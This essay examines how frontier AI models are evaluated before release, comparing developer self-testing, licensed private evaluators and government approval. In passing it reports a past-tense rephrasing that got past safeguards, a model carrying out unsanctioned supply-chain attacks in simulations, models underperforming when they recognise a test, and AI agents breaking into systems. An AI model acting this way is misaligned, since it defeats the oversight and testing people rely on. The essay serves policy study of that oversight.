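# Evaluating large AI models before release: how to design reviews that avoid perverse incentives and bottlenecks

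## What it means to evaluate a model before release

Pre-release evaluation means testing an AI model, its safeguards or its behaviour before anyone outside the company that built it can use it. It mainly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines these as models no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, so a model that isn't improved eventually stops qualifying. A developer is a company that trains such a model, or greatly extends one, and decides when to release it. An evaluator runs or checks the tests, and may be the developer's own staff, a private body such as the nonprofit METR, or a government agency such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

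By May 2026 every major American frontier developer had agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre (then CAISI, now CAISSI) examine models before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The centre had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Private testing is expanding too. In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. But *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reported doubts about the state of the science and evaluators' independence. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) described evaluators as a new class of professionals who audit systems "on behalf of the companies that create them". It is still unsettled who should do the testing and whether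 anyone but the developer may stop a release.

### Three kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do. The simplest version is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. In an uplift study, some people attempt a task with the model's help, others attempt it without, and the evaluator compares the results. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, warns that both measure proxies. Evaluators can't stage a biological attack to test whether a model helps with one, so they measure planning time or the accuracy of laboratory advice instead. Uplift results can also depend on the participants' expertise, which mattered more than access to a language model in a 2024 RAND study of attack planning that CSET cites.

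A safeguard test checks whether the protections around those abilities hold. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters and monitoring. Testers then try to get past these protections, which is called red-teaming. Even very simple methods can work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough.

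A propensity test measures how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. The tester gives the model an ordinary job in a simulated workplace and watches for actions outside its instructions. In September 2026, for example, AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people's systems depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

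Evaluators need to keep these tests separate because the result of one can obscure the result of another. A model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one, and a tester who had only the public version might mistake the refusal for inability. For this reason developers also give the US centre versions with reduced safeguards, as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported.

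### Elicitation, and what a failed attempt proves

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques: writing prompts that break a task into parts, giving the model tools such as a command line, keeping the best of many attempts, and having several copies of the model criticise one another's work. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would. A tester who types in one plain question will therefore see much weaker performance than a determined user will get.

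The results of an evaluation depend on money as well as skill. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect of raising the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) that an agent could use on a task. In one set of hacking exercises, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when allowed 10 million tokens or more. AISI estimates that a simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. For the most advanced models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the length of the hacking tasks they could complete 80% of the time from roughly 2 hours of skilled human work to 14.

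One success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure proves only that this set-up, on this budget, did not bring it out. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the method of elicitation is a claim about a testing configuration. Even if 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3% (the usual 95% upper bound), and at that rate 1,000 attempts would produce about 30 successes on average. That bound holds only for the same prompts, tools and budget.

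Some test failures are informative. On a set of medical questions, AISI found that every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget, which is better evidence of a limit than a score that was still rising when the tokens ran out. But a level score shows only that more compute would not help. A better prompt might still raise it, and a model that recognises a test may underperform. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models with additional safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons.

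### One model on its way to release

Suppose a developer has finished training a model, here called Heron, and plans to release it in six weeks.

A model is reviewed only if it meets a condition, called the trigger. The trigger might be the computing power used in training, a score on a capability test, or a plan to release the model. A legislature or an agency could set it, or the developer could do so in its own safety policy. Training compute is easy to count but is becoming a poorer guide to ability, because developers now make models more capable by letting them compute for longer after training. If release means public release, a trigger tied to it would miss models that only the developer's own staff use. Brundage and colleagues point out that these models can also cause harm.

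The developer then hands Heron over to the evaluator. Someone has to decide what the evaluator receives and how long the review window lasts, meaning the time between receiving Heron and its planned release. A law could set both, but for now developers largely do. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some evaluators had days instead of the weeks they used to have. In November, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that OpenAI's pilot scheme for outside researchers offered much more restricted access than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised.

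The design of a review determines which tests evaluators run and how hard they try to elicit the model's capabilities. Evaluators may choose freely, follow a government standard, or check tests that the developer has already selected. Whoever pays for the compute also influences these choices, since a small budget can limit testing enough to determine the result in advance.

The evaluator then writes a report, and someone must control what it says and who reads it. That could be the evaluator, an agency, or the developer through a confidentiality agreement. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments at Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual errors but not steer the conclusions. They would send the full text to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and release a redacted version to the public.

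Somebody must now decide whether to release Heron as planned, release it with stronger safeguards or to fewer customers, or withhold it. The developer could make this decision alone, or a public authority could have the power to refuse release. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues knew of no established mechanism for checking a developer's own judgement that a risk was acceptable. A bad finding need not lead to a refusal. British and American government testers have found problems that developers then fixed before release.

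The developer usually chooses how quickly and in what form to release a model, though an authority could restrict that choice. The developer might release Heron to a few hundred trusted customers first, or to everyone at once. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine the model's behaviour), anyone can copy them, and the release cannot be reversed.

After that, the developer updates Heron's training, tools or filters, and the version in use drifts away from the one the evaluator tested. Brundage and colleagues say that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions no longer apply. Whoever sets the trigger must also say which changes reopen the review, because an evaluator who had to review every change would never finish, and without any further review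 the original report would end up describing a model that no one uses.

A review on this path can go wrong even when everyone obeys the rules. A rule creates a perverse incentive when it rewards defeating its purpose more than serving it. For example, if outside review begins only when Heron scores above some level in the developer's own tests, the developer can save weeks by doing a poor job of eliciting Heron's capabilities. It can do this without falsifying anything, simply by stopping at 2.5 million tokens.

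A bottleneck is the step whose limited capacity sets the pace of the whole process. Axios describes a real one: evaluators often share a single connection to a model, with a cap on usage. If Heron's evaluator wants to run 100 tasks three times each at 50 million tokens a run, it needs 15 billion tokens, which would take 30 days at a cap of 500 million a day. With a two-week window, the evaluator must drop more than half the work or use fewer tokens per run. Hiring more testers would not speed up the work.

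### Misses and false alarms

A review can make two kinds of error. It can pass a dangerous model (a miss) or hold back a safe one (a false alarm).

Most tests produce something like a score, and somebody has to choose the cut-off above which a model does not pass. Dangerous models tend to score higher than safe ones, but the two groups overlap. Take an invented batch of 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous and 90 safe, and apply two cut-offs to the same scores:

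| Hold back models scoring above | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4 of 10 dangerous models | 5 of 90 safe models |
| 50 | 1 of 10 dangerous models | 20 of 90 safe models |

The stricter cut-off catches three more dangerous models and holds back fifteen more safe ones. Both changes come from moving the cut-off through the range where the scores of safe and dangerous models overlap, not from a better test. This trade-off is usual but not certain, because if no models of one kind score between 50 and 70, the number of that kind held back stays the same. Because dangerous models are rare in this batch, 20 of the 29 models held back at the stricter setting are harmless.

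Only a test that better separates dangerous models from harmless ones can reduce misses and false alarms at the same time. Stronger elicitation may do this by raising the scores of models with a hidden dangerous ability while leaving other models' scores roughly unchanged. An underfunded test lowers the scores of dangerous models towards those of harmless ones, so more of them are missed at the same cut-off. Arguments about whether a review should be strict or lenient are often about the cut-off, when better access or a larger budget might give both sides some of what they want.

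### Test, audit, licence and approval

These four words refer to different things, though people often use them loosely. A test measures a model or its safeguards. A developer can still release a model after an alarming test result, unless a separate rule forbids it.

An audit is an outside check of a developer's claims and practices. An auditor might confirm that the company ran the tests it described, that the filters it advertises are switched on, and that its security would prevent theft of the model's weights. A guest on Lawfare, a publication about law and national security, explained that an audit may look at how staff operate as well as at what the model does. The distinction between an audit and a test is not always clear. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* includes reviews of the company's own evaluation methods as a form of outside assessment. These reviews concern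 testing but are closer to an audit than to a test.

In this debate, a licence usually means a public authority's permission for a private evaluator to do such work. It doesn't indicate whether Heron is safe. An approval applies to the model itself. Where one is required, the developer may not release Heron until an authority grants it, so silence or delay blocks the release just as a refusal would. If no approval is required, the developer releases Heron on the planned date unless somebody acts to stop it.

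Four main positions have formed on how to combine these instruments:

- Developers should test their own models and decide on release themselves, because they know the models best and can move fastest.
- Private evaluators who hold a public licence should do the checking, because developers should not mark their own work and governments may lack the staff and speed.
- A government body should test models before release and report what it finds, but should have no power to block them.
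- A government authority should have to approve each frontier model before release, because a developer under commercial pressure can ignore any finding that does not bind it.

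## The case for developers testing their own models

Developers already do most of the testing before a release, and for now they decide when to release. Defenders of this arrangement argue that a developer can test its own model better and sooner than anyone else. They also argue that publication and the threat of lawsuits will punish a developer that tests badly, so their case doesn't depend on companies being unusually virtuous.

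### Knowledge, compute and time

A developer's staff know what went into a model's training and where earlier versions went wrong. They also control the computers that run the model, so they can test it faster. Under the usage cap, Heron's outside evaluator would have needed 30 days to finish its tests. If the developer gives its own staff ten times that daily allowance, they can finish the same tests in three days.

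Developers can also start testing earlier. If a half-trained version of Heron turns out to be good at designing pathogens, the developer can change the training data or build stronger filters before release. An outsider who first sees Heron two weeks before release can do little except report the problem. In-house tests also run alongside the rest of development, so the release doesn't have to wait until an outside reviewer is available.

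Even outside assessments can depend heavily on the developer. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it had access to the model for ten business days. It relied mainly on background trends and on what Anthropic told it, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks.

In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier developers, describes when outside assessors can help. Its process begins with two in-house steps. Staff first check whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons. If it does, they add safeguards, test them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outside assessors can support both steps but, in the Forum's view, cannot replace them.

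Some outside reviewers might re-run the developer's tests, or ask whether a quiz about pathogens measures the ability to make a weapon. Others attack the model with their own methods, or supply knowledge the company lacks, for instance in classified fields. The Forum thinks such help is most valuable when a model is near or past a threshold, or when the developer is relying on a new kind of safeguard. For a model far from any threshold, a targeted check of the developer's work may be enough.

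The Forum concedes that repeating a test often reveals subtle but important problems, such as errors in the original code or results that change with small changes to a prompt. But it also points to the time and compute required, the risk of exposing company secrets, and a shortage of people who combine subject knowledge with skill in elicitation. There are also no technical standards, so results from different assessors are hard to compare. These are good reasons to use outsiders selectively, but they give less support to the Forum's assumption that the developer should do the selecting.

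Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) want much more independent verification, but they agree in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that a developer's own tests are sometimes enough, depending on how people will use the system. A model that drafts emails may not need an outside evaluator, while the same model may need one if it screens job applicants.

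### Publication as a discipline

If no outsider has to accept a developer's tests, something else must deter careless testing. Publication can do this because customers, rivals and prosecutors can treat a company's public statements about safety as promises and hold the company to them.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, is the leading American example. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details.

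The company must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. It must also regularly send the office summaries of its assessments of risks from models it uses internally. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't require official approval of the model or outside testing.

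New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, similarly requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around publishing safety frameworks, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits from 2028.

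SB 53's weakness is that the state has few ways to find out whether a company has kept its word. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law includes no systematic check on compliance. Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

Legally holding companies to promises they write themselves also creates a perverse incentive to keep those promises vague, because precise promises are easier to break. Suppose Heron's developer publishes a framework in which biologists spend four weeks trying to get weapons advice out of every new model. If it then gives them one week, it has broken the law. A rival that promised only "appropriate expert testing" could legally give its biologists one week.

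*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with twelve co-authors, supports the arrangement behind California's SB 53, in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify their claims. But the report argues that California needs a stronger supply of evaluators and must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. It says the state also still has to decide how much detail to demand, which companies to cover and how to sort the incident reports. One author has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author now works at the state office that receives the incident reports.

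The authors also see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Two of them made the same point when the law passed, in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), which called the law's transparency measures a blueprint for generating evidence. That is a more modest purpose than ensuring each model is safe before release, and SB 53 seems better suited to it.

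### Liability as a discipline

Even without an inspector, a company that expects to pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to keep testing for as long as the tests prevent more harm than they cost. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability works best when the company knows more about the risk than a regulator could, as AI developers say they do. But he also argued that it works badly when the company couldn't pay for all the harm or might never be sued.

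Both problems arise with catastrophic risks. Suppose a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $1 billion. A developer worth $100 billion can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $100 million. It therefore has a financial reason to spend only up to $100 million on removing the risk, a tenth of what the risk would justify. Victims of an attack planned with a model's help may also struggle to prove which model the attacker used, or that the attack would have failed without it. Liability is thus a reasonable argument for letting developers do the testing for everyday failures, but a poor one for letting them do it for the rare disasters that frontier testing is mainly meant to prevent.

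### A developer in a race

The main objection to in-house testing is that developers have an incentive to test too little. A developer that tests for an extra week loses a week of sales and perhaps its lead over competitors, while most of the harm from a problem the tests miss falls on other people.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers days for work that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4, an older model, told the newspaper that testers had found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

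The reply may well be true for known tests, which automation lets a company run in hours. Automation helps less with abilities that nobody has thought to test for, and those are the ones likely to emerge two months into testing. The models in question are long out of date, so the report is not evidence of how long OpenAI's staff spend on tests now. But outside evaluators still get little time. Axios found that some had only days in 2026, and SB 53 sets no minimum testing time.

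A developer also writes up its own results. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledged in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outsiders can read the same evidence differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

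In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and called on developers to improve their models more slowly. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed about the incentives but questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

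In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, that a racing company never slows down. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it at any time, and its competitors have no duty to wait.

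### The September 2026 pledges

The voluntary system changed in September 2026, under what Kalkar and colleagues describe as mounting public and political pressure. AI agents had broken into government data and other organisations' systems. On September 12, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was giving outsiders ongoing access to its safety practices. OpenAI made a similar pledge that month. Both companies promised to embed independent evaluators, who would work inside the company with access much like an employee's.

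The White House then endorsed voluntary oversight for the whole industry. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force.

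Anthropic had already named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Its evaluators will test models and safeguards, observe models during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic noted that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report, and added, "The safety of our models remains our responsibility."

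Accenture is also a major customer of Anthropic's. It runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic is paying for the evaluation directly, though it says pooled or government money would be better.

These arrangements weaken one of the best arguments for purely in-house testing, which is that only employees can get early access to a model. An outside evaluator embedded in the developer's office can also follow a model through training. Embedding doesn't create a queue either, because the evaluator works alongside the developer and cannot delay the release. The developer still controls the terms, as OpenAI's restricted pilot showed.

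That control has caused the most friction over publication. In October Anthropic said that some safety information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would show evaluators the evidence and let them publish their conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company could not veto the six-person METR team's conclusions. But EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, noted that it kept the right to require some redactions.

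For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a serious concern when the subject is how to speed up AI research. METR could disclose that the redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers can therefore see METR's conclusions but can't check the reasoning, because much of the supporting evidence is missing.

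## The case for licensed private evaluators

When METR assessed Anthropic, Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish. Supporters of licensed private evaluators want to take such decisions away from developers without handing all the testing to a government department. A public authority would license private bodies to check developers, and withdraw the licence of any that did poor work. American bills call such a body an independent verification organization, or IVO.

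### From regulatory markets to audits

The idea goes back to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023) they propose that governments require AI companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators. These regulators, both for-profit and nonprofit, would compete for clients. Each would design its own rules and monitoring tools, and the government could authorise it to fine its clients. A company could switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator.

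One danger is that companies would pick the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark addressed this in the first version of their proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). To get and keep a licence, a regulator would have to show that its methods achieved results the government had set. Regulators would then compete on price and convenience, but not on how well they protected the public. For example, a government might set a maximum crash rate for driverless cars and let each regulator decide how to keep its clients below it. The scheme therefore needs results that the government can measure.

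Dean Ball (2025), then a fellow at Fathom, a group that promotes IVOs, proposed a voluntary version of the idea in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. A government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would publish its own safety and security standards. Developers who opted in would submit to a yearly audit, and in return nobody could sue them for damages when a customer misused their model. If a criminal used Heron to defraud people, the victims could sue the criminal but not Heron's developer. The protection would not cover a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as an escape from a test environment.

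Ball argues that lawsuits are a poor way to govern a technology with so many uses. He notes that fraud victims can't sue the phone company, and that if courts took the lead on AI, judges and juries with no special knowledge would write the first safety standards. But protecting certified developers from lawsuits, as Ball proposes, removes some of the pressure on them to test for everyday failures. Less is lost for catastrophes, where that pressure was already weak. The public gains only if certification requires more care than lawsuits did. Ball accepts that legislators could limit the protection, for example to incidents causing less than $500 million of property damage.

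Ball was also one of the many co-authors of the plan that Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, which borrows from financial auditing. Auditors would compare a company's practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice, but would not write rules for it. An accreditation programme would certify auditors at several levels and in particular specialties. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" would oversee them, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. To encourage companies to take part, Brundage and colleagues look to insurers and government buyers, who could make an audit a condition of a contract.

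Common standards leave less room for lenient auditors than a market in which every regulator writes its own, but also less room for the experiments that Hadfield, Clark and Ball hope for. Brundage and colleagues try to keep some of that freedom by letting auditors choose their methods and change the scope of an audit when problems appear.

### What the state laws require

Four state laws already use private evaluators, but only the one in Illinois obliges a developer to hire one. Kalkar and colleagues set out their terms as of October 2026:

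| Law | What it does | Who must undergo evaluation | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Lets a state agency designate qualified IVOs | Nobody | Would-be IVOs need designation by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Makes AI auditors register with the state | Nobody | Registration by 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires a yearly outside audit covering catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | From 2028 |
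| Connecticut HB 5222 | Sets up a pilot with up to five approved IVOs | Nobody, though companies may volunteer | Passed in May 2026 |

California's SB 813 creates a supply of recognised evaluators but no demand for them. To be recognised, an organisation must show the state's Government Operations Agency that it has expertise, independence and documented methods. Illinois creates demand and requires auditors to be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but it names no authority to decide who qualifies.

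Connecticut's pilot comes closest to Ball's bargain. The Department of Consumer Protection approves the evaluators, who assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. A company that passes can use the result as supporting evidence if somebody sues it. That is much weaker than immunity, since a court can still decide that the company was careless. (The bill number is the one that Kalkar and colleagues give for an omnibus law with many other provisions.)

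### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal would require the largest developers to hire an IVO. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026, as H.R. 9925, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). On November 19, Trahan released a summary of her revised version, with the full text to follow, Targeted News Service reported.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised bill still relies on IVOs and would still let the government block dangerous models. It sets no binding federal safety standards and, unlike the July bill, would not override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, and Congress has passed neither version.

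The July bill set out the scheme in more detail. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's SB 53, and sorted their developers by size. Large developers, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, would have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they had followed it. Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in development spending, would also have to retain a licensed IVO. Rep. Trahan's office describes the IVO's assessment as ongoing, while Kalkar and colleagues list it as twice a year.

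An IVO would have to judge whether a vague promise of "appropriate expert testing" is good enough, whereas an auditor who checks compliance would have to pass a developer that kept it. This would remove much of the incentive to be vague that SB 53 creates.

Supporters also like the bill's flexibility. Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises it for licensing evaluators instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom argues that competing IVOs could improve their methods as the science develops, while the government could revoke the licence of any whose work failed in practice.

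The July bill gave evaluators a loose test, however. A developer's precautions were acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. Two careful evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about how much Heron will do for medicine. In a September letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition including Consumer Reports and Common Cause called for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government itself.

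Heron's release would not have had to wait for the IVO's opinion. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it had 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who alone could suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

### A single body funded by the industry

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed one central standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded watchdog that polices American brokers under a federal agency's supervision. He wanted the new body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

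The body would set benchmarks and treat any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model. At first, developers would share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Private auditors would help. The body would initially consult developers about the tests, but later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the procedure had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

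Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk all praised the plan, and Clark called it "excellent". This wide support makes the plan easier to adopt, but it is weak evidence that the body would be strict, because most of these people lead companies it would supervise.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three fellows of American policy institutes, think a body of this kind could work but see five problems with it. The first is independence, since the industry would fund it. FINRA's board has more public governors than industry representatives, but a board's interests can still drift. They would prevent AI companies' money from influencing the definition of "safe" or "tested". Companies would instead pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of public service would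 run the evaluations.

Unlike FINRA, a body with early access to every frontier model would have to deal with national security. It would be a prime target for spies, and some of its findings would be dangerous to publish. Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding in advance which results are public, which go only to the developer and which are classified. A small group of intelligence staff could help improve the tests but would not write them.

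They also doubt that foreign governments would trust an American body funded by American companies, or that the public would trust one that ignored jobs and privacy. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, and set aside money to study effects on people's rights. For the fourth problem, access and talent, they would tie companies' funding to several years of guaranteed access, including to unreleased models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its money or its access. Scholarships and stable careers would help make evaluators less drawn to jobs at the companies they test.

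The fifth problem, measurement, is the hardest to reconcile with Hassabis' plan. Nguyen and colleagues say that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate for one version soon goes out of date. They would instead certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and say openly that early results are provisional. Hassabis eventually wants a pass to decide whether a company can sell a model in the United States, which demands far more confidence in the test. He makes that step conditional on the procedure proving "effective and robust", but does not say who would judge this or how.

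### When competition helps, and when it hurts

With a single body, developers don't have to choose an evaluator, but any benefits that competition might bring are lost. Ball expects competing bodies to hold down costs, try new methods and specialise, for instance in models with published weights. If one evaluator found a way to elicit Heron's hacking ability in two days instead of ten, developers would have a reason to hire it, at no loss to the public.

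This reasoning assumes that clients can't gain by choosing a worse evaluator. That is true of an insurer deciding whether to cover Heron, which wants an accurate report, but not of a developer that needs a certificate by Friday and wants a pass. If the licensing authority can't tell careful work from careless work, evaluators who pass more models will win more business, and careful evaluators will have to lower their standards or leave the market. Public licensing alone doesn't prevent this. Kalkar and colleagues recall that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that could not get a top rating from one government-designated rating agency went to another.

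Shopping around for evaluators is harmful even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose Heron is dangerous, and each of three evaluators has a 20% chance of missing the danger. A developer that hires one has a 20% chance of passing. If it can hire all three and show the authority only the best report, its chance rises to 49%, assuming independent errors. The authority therefore needs to know about every evaluation a developer starts, including those it abandons. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record a plan before testing begins and justify any later change. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for favourable auditors.

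Ball's own safeguard is to punish the clients of a lax evaluator. If the commission revoked an evaluator's licence, every developer it had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits, including those that had done nothing wrong. Developers would then have a reason to avoid evaluators known for leniency. Ball admits that this penalty is blunt, and it would also be hard to use in such a small industry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. If three of them used the same evaluator, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits, and a government might well hesitate to do that.

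There are so few developers that an evaluator would lose a fifth of its possible market if it lost one client, which gives it a strong reason not to offend any of them. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private market built from nothing. That argument weakens if many more companies need evaluation.

Waiting for bad outcomes is also a poor way to catch a careless evaluator. If a careful evaluator has three clients, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, it has a 98.5% chance of getting through five years without one. If a careless evaluator has three clients, each with a 1% chance, it still has an 86% chance of doing so. The government can hardly tell the two apart from their records, so it can't check the results on which Hadfield and Clark wanted licences to depend. The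 courts might not help either. According to PolicyRisk, the July version of the FRONTIER Act gave IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. This may persuade more evaluators to enter the market, but it leaves the licensing authority with nearly all the work of catching careless ones.

The authority would have to inspect the evaluations themselves. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it review a random sample, along with the evaluations that matter most and those that draw credible complaints, much as the PCAOB reviews financial audits. An evaluator whose conclusions lacked support would have to repeat the tests at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, it could not take new work and could lose its designation. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar IVOs from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, because an evaluator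 that hopes for a large consulting contract has another reason to be lenient.

They also recommend a method from forensic science, in which laboratory staff sometimes receive test cases mixed in with real ones. An authority could likewise send evaluators a model with a hidden hacking ability and record who finds it. The government could then measure evaluators' performance long before any catastrophe and require a minimum detection rate for a licence. A planted ability may be easier to find than a natural one, so an evaluator with a good score could still miss some dangers, but a bad score would be a sound reason to suspend it.

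### Laws ahead of institutions

None of the state laws in the table describes supervision this thorough. Kalkar and colleagues complain that "momentum is outpacing design", and that the criteria and institutions needed to accredit AI evaluators do not yet exist. They want separate bodies to set standards, validate test methods, license evaluators and settle disputes over access. The licensing body should not run evaluations itself, since it would then be supervising its own competitors.

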